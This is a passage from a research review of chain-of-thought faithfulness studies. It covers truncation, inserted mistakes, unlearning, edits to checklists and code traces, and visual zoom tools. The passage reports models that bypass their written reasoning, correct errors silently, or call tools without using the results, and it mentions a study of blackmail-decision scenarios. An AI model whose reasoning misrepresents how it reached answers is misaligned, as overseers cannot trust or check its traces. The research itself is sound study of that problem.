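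A developer who can't make the messages complete can still limit the bypass to one stage. In one pipeline, only one message lost information. Showing the problem again to every stage raised Gemma-3-12B's score by 25.0 points, and showing it only to the stage after the incomplete message raised it by 23.5. The other stages could remain isolated, and a reader would know where to suspect a bypass. These results come from maths problems and models with at most 24 billion parameters, and the researchers warn against assuming losses of this size in other kinds of work.

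Many agents can now hand part of a task to a subagent, which is another run of a model with its own context. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), a subagent doesn't see the main context, so the main agent has to pass on whatever the subagent needs. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex tend to use subagents more to work on several things at once than to keep information separate.

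The separation also fails if the main agent passes on too much. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without special training, sometimes gave subagents the original question verbatim. If that question suggested an answer, the suggestion would reach the subagent unchanged. The main agent also doesn't see the subagents' steps, so a reader needs the subagents' logs as well as the main trace to see how the subagents reached their results.

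Isolating each subquestion may still help in a different way, by leading the model to put more of its work into the trace. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning on the same problem presented alone, next to a second problem, and late in a long conversation, and reports that the extra context shortens the reasoning.

### Wording and knowledge in the weights

Written text can leak information as soft concepts do, even though it consists of whole words instead of probabilities. The digit experiments showed that many hard values together can reveal a good deal, and every word in a subquestion is a choice among many. Suppose the user suggests that Paramore formed first. The model could ask "When was Paramore formed?" or "Was Paramore already playing in the early 1990s?" Both are reasonable questions, but the second passes on some of the suggestion, and a reader who sees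 only the subquestion has no reason to object.

A fixed template for subquestions would leave less room for this. It would also exclude questions that don't fit the template, as the fixed set of modules excluded some questions in DROP.

Separating contexts does not remove what the model learned in training. When the model answers that The Shins formed in 1996, the trace shows the date but not where it came from or what else the model associates with the band. The model may also be able to answer the whole question at once, much as the text network could with `extract-answer`. Without reasoning, Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model got 72.8% of questions right with no worked examples and 79.7% with them. It could therefore answer most of the questions without its subquestions, although planted mistakes show that it often used them.

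He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a limit on what a model can do this way. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive operations before it has to write something down. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy possible with a fixed number of such passes, however long the problem. If someone replaces the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, the loss must be at least:

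loss ≥ accuracy with reasoning − ceiling

One of their tasks amounts to tracking a long series of rearrangements of five objects, where each result depends on the one before. For long enough series, the ceiling on accuracy is no better than chance. Small models that wrote down each intermediate result solved series of every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results.

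On competition maths, where the ceiling is unknown, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of models with up to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Some of that loss may arise because the models are not used to answering after an empty chain of thought. Even so, the models evidently have much less scope to bypass the reasoning with knowledge in their weights on these problems than on the questions about bands. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) reduced it as much as erasing everything. The answer step apparently needed the contents of the sentences but not their order.

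The limit applies whether or not people can understand the reasoning, so a necessary chain of thought could still mislead its readers. The limit also gives no protection against influences that take little computation. A model can adopt a user's suggested answer in a single pass, even on a problem that would take many written steps to solve.

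## Whether measures for typed outputs work on free text

Subramanian and colleagues relied on three things to score `find[dogs]`. The module had one fixed job, so people could agree on what it should return. Annotators could draw boxes to mark the correct output. The module also returned boxes, so a formula could compare the two.

A sentence in a chain of thought usually has no fixed job. There is also usually no single correct sentence for annotators to write, because another good solution might never mention the brown dog. Even if they wrote one, it would be hard to check with a formula whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

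Researchers can test whether the answer depends on a step without having a correct version of that step, but they need to know how the answer should change when they edit it. In the dog program, they can work this out by addition, but in free text it is often unclear. If they changed "the right one is brown" to "the right one is a puppy", a careful reader could not tell whether the answer should change.

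### Checklists, queries and code traces

Some language-model traces fall between these extremes because the model has to fill in a form before it answers. Somov and colleagues tested 12 models on four such tasks, each with a fixed rule that turns the completed form into the answer.

| Task | What the model writes first | Rule for the answer | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist of items marked true or false | Count the true items | Flip an entry |
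| Check a claim | Yes-or-no answers to questions about the evidence | Combine them into a verdict | Flip an answer |
| Check a statement against a table | Query in a small formal language | Run the query | Change a column or comparison |
| Predict a program's output | Value of each variable at each line | Finish running the program | Change a value |

The datasets include correct checklists, queries and traces, so the researchers could have scored each entry much as the audit scored `find`. They used the correct versions to decide which forms needed correcting, and they measured dependence with two other scores. Let m be the form the model wrote, y its answer, and C the rule. An asterisk marks the edited form and the answer the model gives after the edit:

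self-consistency = share of items where y = C(m)

strong faithfulness = share of items where y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*)

Strong faithfulness also requires the answer to follow the edit, because a self-consistent model may have bypassed its form.

In one example, a student explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The model marked seven checklist items as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, left the student's text unchanged and asked for the grade again. The model answered 6, so it passed both parts of the test.

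The code task works the same way. One example program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change this to y = 7, the output should become 14. A model that still answers 8 has calculated it from the program or the input rather than from the edited value.

The table shows how far the scores fall from self-consistency to strong faithfulness.

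| Task | Average of 12 models | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grades | 0.63 → 0.46 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.70 |
| Claims | 0.70 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.59 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.10 |
| Tables | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.56 |
| Program output | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.60 → 0.43 | 0.66 → 0.24 | 0.74 → 0.16 |

On the code task, Qwen3-235B was the most self-consistent and most accurate model, with 71% of outputs correct. Yet it gave the output implied by the edited trace only 17% of the time, compared with 47% for Llama-3.1-70B. Weak arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, since the more accurate model followed the edits less. Somov and colleagues suggest that the stronger models read the program and worked out the output directly.

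Chemistry grades depend on the rubric, so a model can hardly guess them from the student's text alone. The larger models followed edits best when grading chemistry. Claims are easier to judge without a checklist. On average, the models got 82% of verdicts right without one and 59% with one.

A model can fail to follow an edit without having ignored it. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0 on the table task even for self-consistency, before any edits were made, probably because it could not write a usable query or work out its result. When ordinary software ran the rule in place of the model, most of the gap between the two scores disappeared. But that change removes both the difficult calculation and the opportunity to bypass the form.

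The model may also have good reason to reject the edit. The program still returns 8 for an input of 3, and the standard prompt did not tell the model to trust the trace over the program. The researchers therefore added a warning that someone might have altered the form, and told the model to treat the form as the ultimate truth. This raised Qwen3-32B's strong faithfulness on claims from 0.50 to 0.76 but barely changed Qwen3-235B's score on code. Confusion about which source to follow explains some failures, but probably not Qwen3-235B's failure on code.

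The same instruction reduced Qwen3-235B's accuracy on claims to 0%. Even guessing between the two possible verdicts would almost certainly do better, so the scoring probably failed to recognise the model's output. The same problem may have affected its low scores under the standard prompt, so the fall from 0.45 to 0.10 in the table is weak evidence about faithfulness.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The difference was clearest for chemistry grades and tables, and smallest for claims. A teacher who corrects a checklist therefore can't rely on the grade changing to match. But the researchers could introduce errors only into forms the model had got right, and could correct only forms it had got wrong, so the two kinds of edit involved different items. The forms it got wrong probably came from harder items, on which the model may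 also have been worse at applying the rule. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models resist corrections as such.

In one case, the model marked four checklist items as true but gave a grade of 6, so its answer disagreed with its checklist. With the correct checklist, which had two true items, it gave a grade of 2. The correction worked even though the model had failed to add up its own entries.

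### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

Free text has no rule that gives the new answer, so researchers usually record only whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using four kinds of edit:

- Truncation: cut the reasoning after a given sentence and ask for the answer.
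- Inserted mistake: replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrase: reword the beginning and let the model continue.
- Filler: replace all the reasoning with dots.

For the first two, the researchers calculated a score from 0 to 1. The score is roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the text. The table shows five of the eight question sets.

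| Questions | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Truncation | Inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a text | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Exams in many subjects | 68% → 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions by only one point, yet the model's answers depended on its reasoning more for those questions than for most other sets. The model could therefore use its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

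The score for easy science is low because the model got 96% of these questions right without writing anything, so removing or damaging the text could hardly change its answer. The text might still describe how the model reached that answer, much as a person can explain a sum they did in their head, but truncating the text can't show whether the description is accurate or invented.

For the same reason, the scores depend on the model as well as the text. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On simple sums, reasoning also changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. Their results show only that a less capable model relies more on the text, which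 leaves fewer ways for the reasoning to be unfaithful but does not make it complete.

An inserted mistake can also affect the calculation without changing the recorded answer. In one multiple-choice algebra problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, so the test registered a change. If it had chosen the option nearest to 6%, which was 7.2%, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would have suggested that it had ignored the mistake.

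When the reasoning is paraphrased, by contrast, the answer should stay the same. The researchers used paraphrasing to check whether the wording contained a hidden code that helped the model, and accuracy barely changed. This is evidence against a code, but a model that ignored its reasoning would also pass. The filler test checked whether the model benefits only from the extra computation it does while writing. Filler dots did not raise accuracy, so for this model the content or form of real sentences must have mattered.

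Each of these four tests rules out one way reasoning can be unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so they could not tell how much weight to give each test.

### Erasing a step from the model's weights

If an experimenter deletes "Paris is the capital of France" from a chain of thought, the model still knows it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore remove the information from the model's weights:

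1. Ask the question with and without reasoning, and keep it only if both answers agree.
2. Take one sentence of the reasoning and train the model briefly to make its content words less probable, while keeping its output on other sentences stable.
3. Ask the altered model the question again, without reasoning.
4. Restore the original model and repeat with the next sentence.

The reasoning passes if erasing any one sentence changes the answer. A finer score measures how far the probability of the original answer falls:

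effect of a step = P(answer, original model) − P(answer, model without the step)

Clumsy erasure could change the answer by damaging the model overall. To check for this, the researchers asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set. On average, about 95% or more of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a broad exam hardly changed.

Across four small models and four question sets, between 22% and 71% of the chains passed. Erasure often changed more answers than inserted mistakes did. For Llama-3-8B on elementary science questions, erasure changed 44% of answers and inserted mistakes changed 18%. The order reversed for Phi-3 on questions that combine several facts, where erasure changed 22% and inserted mistakes changed 50%.

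Tutek and colleagues give three possible explanations for an unchanged answer. The erasure may have missed the knowledge the model used, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The test gives a lower bound on how much the model relies on the knowledge in its written reasoning, which is narrower than the test's name suggests. The altered model answers without writing any reasoning, so the test shows that the model needs the knowledge in a sentence, but not that writing the sentence had any effect. A model could pass by deciding on its answer and then writing a justification that happens to mention the right fact. The first step also excludes questions that the model can answer only by reasoning in writing, unless the two answers happen to agree. The test suits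 facts better than descriptions of the case at hand. For example, "The right one is brown" refers to a single photograph, so there is nothing in the weights to erase.

The researchers also found that settings which erased sentences more thoroughly changed more answers, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. But they acknowledge that stronger erasure also does more unintended damage. That damage could account for part of the correlation.

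People could not tell which steps mattered by reading them. Their ratings of how well each step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured effects. An annotator's rating of a step is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention, even if the annotator correctly judges whether the step is true.

### When the model repairs the edit

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests an agent based on GPT-4o. After the agent reasons its way to an answer, a second model reverses the logic of the first reasoning step, and the agent continues from there to a new answer. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores how similar the two answers are. If they are nearly the same despite a substantial edit, the paper counts the case as a violation.

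Khanzadeh reports violation rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater". The size of the study is unclear. The set-up describes 500 questions, but the discussion refers to 30 traces, which are too few to produce those rates. A rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% at least 12, which already makes 35.

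The interpretation is a bigger problem than the sample. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual view. Suppose it wrote, "The first statement is wrong, because the evidence shows that humans cause warming." A reader could then see why the agent gave its answer. The reversed step had no lasting effect, but only because a visible step overruled it. Counting this as a violation would penalise the agent for correcting an error openly.

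A model can write a wrong intermediate result and still give the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction and report that it is frequent in multi-step maths, where the model may remember the answer. A reader of the trace would then think that the wrong line led to the right answer.

To tell the two apart, someone has to read what the model writes after the edit. Models can openly correct Lanham's inserted mistakes too, so an unchanged answer there is ambiguous in the same way. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem because their models must answer immediately after the edited form. An unchanged answer can then come from a bypass or a failure to apply the rule, but not from a correction the researchers overlooked.

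*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes a related distinction between truncating a model's reasoning, which tests whether the model needs it, and injecting an error, which tests whether wrong reasoning limits what the model does next. A model may need to write out a long calculation and still notice when someone has changed a line of it.

### Text the model would not have written

An edited sentence may have little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined this in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The researchers inserted sentences such as arguments against blackmail. These were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs. Most had almost no effect on the decision.

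The researchers then let the model write the replacement. They generated many possible next sentences from the same point and selected those with the intended meaning. These had larger effects than the handwritten sentences, and more often in the expected direction. If the researchers had tested only handwritten sentences, the reasoning would have seemed hardly to matter.

Even the model's own sentences from other runs had little effect, so matching its style isn't enough. That casts some doubt on the common remedy of imitating the model's style. For instance, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has another model write the next step, with instructions to begin with phrases such as "I need to". The step then sounds like the original reasoning, but the model under test might still never have taken it at that point.

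Unfamiliar text can also make a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. Truncation may leave an incomplete or nonsensical argument, and the model may become less certain because the text is strange, regardless of what the missing part said. The checklists in Somov and colleagues' study have less of this problem, because every entry must be true or false and an edited entry has the same form as any other. Edits to typed outputs can still produce odd content, as when a trace gives y = 7 straight after x = 3 in a program that adds 1.

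### How selecting correct answers changes the score

Before editing anything, many researchers discard the questions that the model got wrong. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls this standard practice and says it is done to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. The 2020 audit instead averaged over right and wrong answers.

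Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how much this choice matters. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the model responds to the edit as it should. Then:

score on correct answers − score on all answers = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive when the model responds properly more often on items it gets right than on items it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers five of ten questions correctly, and it follows the edit on four of those five and two of the other five. Its score is 80% on the correct answers and 60% overall. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, and dividing by the accuracy of 0.5 gives the 20-point difference.

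The formula is simple algebra and holds for any data. To measure the difference in practice, Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which a program could calculate the right answer after every edit.

| Model | Problems | Score on all | Score on correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 points |
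| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 points |

Only the first two gaps are individually statistically significant. Difficulty explains part of the GLM-5.3 gap, because the model both answered correctly more often and handled edits better on problems with fewer operations. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of the gap, and the cause of the rest has not been established. Counting missing or unreadable responses as failures also widened the gaps, though all four remained positive without those responses.

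Each edited problem in these experiments was a separate task with one intermediate value changed, and the model solved it from the start. The experiments did not edit the models' own reasoning. A model that can solve the original problem can probably solve the edited one, so a positive covariance is unsurprising. The formula applies equally to edited reasoning, but the gap could be much larger or smaller there.

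It could even have the opposite sign. If a model's correct answers come mostly from a bypass, edits to its reasoning won't change its answers on the questions it gets right. Keeping only correct answers would then make its reasoning look less faithful than it is overall. This is plausible for Qwen3-235B on code, where it seems to have been accurate because it could read the program.

Tutek and colleagues keep questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, whether or not it is right, while hint tests keep cases where the hint changed the answer. Scores from these tests therefore describe different sets of traces, and comparing them directly can mislead even when both tests work perfectly.

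### Whether the measures agree

Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed a hint test because it did not mention the hint. More than 20% of this reasoning was faithful by the filler test in many settings, and as much as 60% was for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint. At least half of that model's eligible reasoning was faithful by the erasure test. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse pattern, doing better on the filler test than on the erasure test. The choice of test can therefore change which model's reasoning seems more faithful.

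Some disagreement is expected because the hint test checks for an omission and the other two check for dependence. Disagreement between tests with the same purpose is more worrying.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to score better on one test at a time. If truncation, inserted mistakes, paraphrase and filler all measured the same quality, improving the score on one should usually improve the scores on the others. This happened in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Unrelated tests would give about 36 in each case. Training for the erasure test carried over more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tests capture related but distinct properties.

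Agreement between the tests would not prove them right. To check that, researchers need cases in which they already know the model's reasons. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) constructed such cases by altering facts. One question was how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The normal answer is two, the grape and the kiwifruit. A model that accepts that countertops are fruits and grapes are furniture also answers two, but it counts the countertop and the kiwifruit. The researchers wrote an explanation for each version of the facts and checked whether a test gave the higher score to the one that matched the version the model had used. Guessing would succeed half the time.

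| Test | Single facts | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 75% / 42% | 47% / 29% | 49% / 47% |
| Filler | 82% / 28% | 43% / 27% | 52% / 47% |
| Inserted mistake | 49% / 41% | 58% / 42% | 44% / 55% |
| Paraphrase | 56% / 56% | 61% / 58% | 51% / 54% |

The first figure in each pair is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B. Across these tasks and a fourth on analogies, only the paraphrase test scored above 50% in all eight cases, and the difference was statistically significant in just five. On multi-step questions, no test did significantly better than guessing. On single facts, the filler test did very well with one model and much worse than guessing with the other.

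These figures come from versions of the tests that measure changes in the model's confidence. The results were far worse when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, which discards most of the information in a small change. For Qwen2.5-7B on single facts, the filler test's result fell from 82% to under 1%, because both explanations usually got the same score and a tie counted as a failure.

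A weakness of this check is that the model has to adopt the altered facts. The main experiments put those facts in the prompt, and the model seems to have accepted them more reliably for single facts than for counting. The explanations were also short texts that the researchers supplied, not long reasoning by the model. The results are a reason for caution about these tests, but they don't reliably rank them.

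Jia and colleagues instead checked their measures against an outside criterion, how readily two models mention hints. The measures based on the spread of possible answers and on small changes to the text ranked the models as expected. A measure that hides the reasoning from the answer step did not, and the researchers judged it unreliable by itself. But Zaman and Srivastava dispute that mentioning hints is a good standard for faithfulness, so passing this check is weaker evidence than it seems that a measure works.

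### What works on free text, and when

Comparing each step with a correct version works for language models when the step has a fixed format and someone can fill it in correctly, as with the chemistry checklists. In free-text reasoning, it works only for lines that software or a person can check separately, such as sums. Scoring those lines does not measure whether the sentences around them are correct.

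An experimenter can edit a step without knowing the correct one. The edit only needs to have a clear consequence, and the model has to be able to work out that consequence. The experimenter can easily check the model's ability by giving it the edited step in a problem where nothing contradicts that step. If the model gets the wrong answer there too, its failure to follow the edit elsewhere is little evidence of what it relied on.

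When free text is edited, a change to the answer the edit implies is much stronger evidence that the answer depends on the text than a change alone, because strange or incomplete text can shift a model's answer in any direction. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. It is informative if the model could plausibly have written the edited sentence at that point, the answer was not already certain, and the model did not correct the edit in the text that followed. Few of the free-text studies establish all three conditions.

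A fixed format removes much of this uncertainty, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the trace. A model that can still see the question may work from that instead. When Qwen3-235B had both the program and the edited trace, it apparently worked from the program.

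## Whether models use what their tools return

Models that crop and enlarge parts of a photograph while they reason are the closest current equivalent of visual module networks. A crop request specifies a region, much as `find[dogs]` marks boxes, so anyone can check whether the region contains the right object. But the model still has the whole photograph, so it can request a crop of the brown dog and then answer from the whole photograph without using the crop.

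In their August 2026 audit, *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues tested whether the returned crops affect the answers of six open-weight models. Four of the models, DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme, are further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The other two are the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Most of the detailed results are for V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in high-resolution photographs.

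### Three paths to the answer

A model can answer directly from the photograph and the question, or it can use what a crop shows. The audit adds a third possibility, that the text of the tool call itself influences the answer. For example, a model that writes "let me zoom in on the brown dog" may become more confident that the dog is brown, whatever image the tool returns.

Wang and colleagues intervened at three levels. At the policy level (the model's overall way of working), they compared accuracy with and without tools. At the trajectory level (one complete run on a question), they replaced every returned crop with a same-shaped crop from a random place in the photograph. At the step level, they replaced one crop and kept everything before it unchanged. The table shows the results of the first two interventions on V\*.

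| Model | No tools | Tools | Tools with random crops | Random-crop runs that reached the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Replacing the returned crops with random ones raised DeepEyes's accuracy by 0.5 points (one question) and cut Mini-o3's by 64.2 points. Thyme's small change is weaker evidence about whether it uses its crops than DeepEyes's is, because Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so there were few crops to replace, while DeepEyes made about one call per question.

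One question was what a glove is made of. Before zooming in, DeepEyes wrote that rubber is common for gloves used with food and that it would check. The researchers returned random coloured dots, but DeepEyes described the glove as blue and smooth and answered "rubber". Mini-o3, which received a crop from elsewhere in the photograph, wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and asked for another crop.

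Mini-o3 scored low partly because it kept calling the tool. Every new crop was also wrong, so its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and most runs reached the limit of 12. Runs that ended without an answer counted as failures. When the researchers required an answer at the limit, Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, still far below its usual 87.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose much more, from 30.4% to 73.0%, so most of its loss had come from missing answers.

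### Visual Evidence Gain

Accuracy changes only when the final choice changes. To detect smaller effects, the audit uses Visual Evidence Gain (VEG), which measures how much the content of one crop moves the model towards the correct answer. The researchers interrupt the model, prompt it to answer at once, and read the probability of each option. From these they calculate a gap:

gap = P(correct option) − P(most probable wrong option)

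They then compare the gap after the real crop with the gap after a random crop. The call and all the earlier text are the same in both cases:

VEG = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

Suppose a model is asked what colour the right-hand dog is. Before the tool call, it gives "brown" a probability of 0.50 and "black" 0.40, a gap of 0.10. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, a gap of 0.75. If the tool instead returns a random crop of grass, they are 0.60 and 0.30, a gap of 0.30. The gap grows by 0.65 after the real crop, but it also grows by 0.20 after the grass, so VEG is the difference, 0.45.

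The averages on V\* differ greatly between models.

| Model | Change in gap, real crop | Change in gap, random crop | VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

For DeepEyes, a random crop produced 87% of the increase that the real crop did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the call itself. Another possible reason is that DeepEyes, which usually zooms before it answers, is less confident when the researchers force it to answer early. This would not distort VEG, which compares two answers given after the call.

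A near-zero VEG can also mean that the model was already confident. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the gap was above 0.95 before the crop arrived. In the rest, VEG averaged 0.55, so the model did use its crops when it was less confident. But in runs that ended in a wrong answer, its VEG averaged −0.20, meaning the real crops left it further from the correct answer than random ones would have. Mini-o3's crops became less useful as it kept zooming, with VEG falling from 0.104 for the first call to 0.011 for the fourth and later ones.

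### Idle calls

The audit sorts every run into one of four groups by fixed rules. Runs with no calls form one group. A run counts as "calling without looking" if the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. Any remaining run counts as "looking without planning" if it reached the call limit or kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95, and as "calibrated" otherwise.

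| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

By this measure, 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs and 34.6% of Mini-o3's called the tool without using the result. DeepEyes's figure barely changes with the thresholds, but Mini-o3's ranges from 29.8% to 45.0% across the values the researchers tried.

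"Calling without looking" is too strong a name for some of these runs. If a model is already confident that a dog is brown, a picture of grass gives no evidence against that answer. The model might still change its answer if the crop showed a black dog, but the audit did not test crops that contradict the answer. The rule also includes runs in which every crop pushed the model the wrong way, because a negative VEG is below 0.01 too, even though those crops did affect the answer. There can't be many such runs for Qwen3-VL-8B, which got only 9% of the questions wrong.

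The models' text gives the label some independent support. In about 58% of these runs, the final answer already appeared in the reasoning before the tool call, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

Wang and colleagues also found that, where tools raised accuracy, most of the gain came from calibrated runs. Calibrated runs added 7.6 points to Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, and small losses in other runs reduced the overall gain to 6.9 points. For Mini-o3, calibrated runs contributed 3.3 points of the 5.5-point gain. The grouping favours this result, because VEG is positive only when a crop moves the model towards the correct answer, so runs with a positive VEG are likely to be ones where tools improved accuracy.

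A model may not use a crop because the crop often contains nothing the model lacks. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) took questions that three models got wrong from the whole photograph but right after a zoom. Instead of zooming, they enlarged the same region using only the pixels the model had already received. Even when the model's first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the original photograph, this fixed 47–73% of the failures, compared with 1–3% for enlarging a random region. The models had received the detail but could not read it at that size, so a model that gets better at reading small details needs the crop less, even if it still calls the zoom tool.

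### Training on calls without images

The other August 2026 study, *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* by Shao, Yang and colleagues, removed the returned images during training. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples in which a model reasons, writes code to crop the photograph and continues reasoning. One version received the crops as usual. A version called TextCall received, in both training and testing, a short note in place of each crop saying that the image had been skipped. The table gives accuracy on V\* and on two versions of HR-Bench, another test with high-resolution images.

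| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.63% | 71.25% | 68.62% |
| Untrained, with tools | 62.83% | 54.75% | 50.00% |
| 9,500 examples, crops returned | 71.73% | 63.00% | 54.00% |
| 9,500 examples, crops withheld | 76.96% | 71.50% | 67.00% |
| 65,000 examples, crops returned | 78.53% | 69.25% | 64.38% |
| 65,000 examples, crops withheld | 78.01% | 73.12% | 67.50% |

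With 9,500 examples, the model without crops got ten more V\* questions right than the model with crops, and with 65,000 it got one fewer. Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit usually credited to the image comes from the text of the call, which specifies where to look and what to look for.

But on V\*, the untrained model scored 80.63% by answering directly, higher than any of the four trained versions. Training mostly recovered the accuracy lost by putting an untrained model into a tool-using format. The comparison therefore shows that the crops were unnecessary for this recovery, but it gives little evidence about what crops could add to a model that already uses tools well.

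The study's control experiments also weaken the claim about the text. Using 9,500 examples and no crops, the researchers removed parts of what the model had to write. V\* accuracy fell from 76.96% to 67.02% without the cropping code and to 64.92% without the reasoning, but rose to 79.06% without either. Shao and colleagues explain that this last model had learned nothing about where to look and in effect answered directly. The same explanation could account for much of TextCall's success. The full text did help on a test of counting and spatial relations, where accuracy was 70.93% with it and 63.21% without code or reasoning.

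The coordinates did not have to be right either. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, models trained with coordinates shuffled between examples averaged 78.6% over four tests, compared with 78.3% for models trained with correct coordinates. This resembles the maze experiments, in which search logs from the wrong maze helped small models as much as correct logs did. The coordinates in such a trace may not be the place the model examined.

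In another part of the study, Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.5% of questions correctly when given the original photograph and 73.1% when given only the text that another model had written before its first crop. This comparison does not test the value of crops, because the photograph was the original. The model that wrote the text had also seen the photograph and may have described the relevant detail. Shao and colleagues found the final answer in the code of only 5 out of 1,000 examples, but it is more likely to appear in the reasoning.

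After further training with reinforcement learning, the model that received real crops stopped calling the tool and answered directly, while the model that received no crops still wrote calls on about 75% of questions. The number of calls in a trace is therefore a poor guide to how much information the model gets from them. All the main comparisons come from one base model, one set of training examples and one random seed.

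### Why the two studies need not conflict

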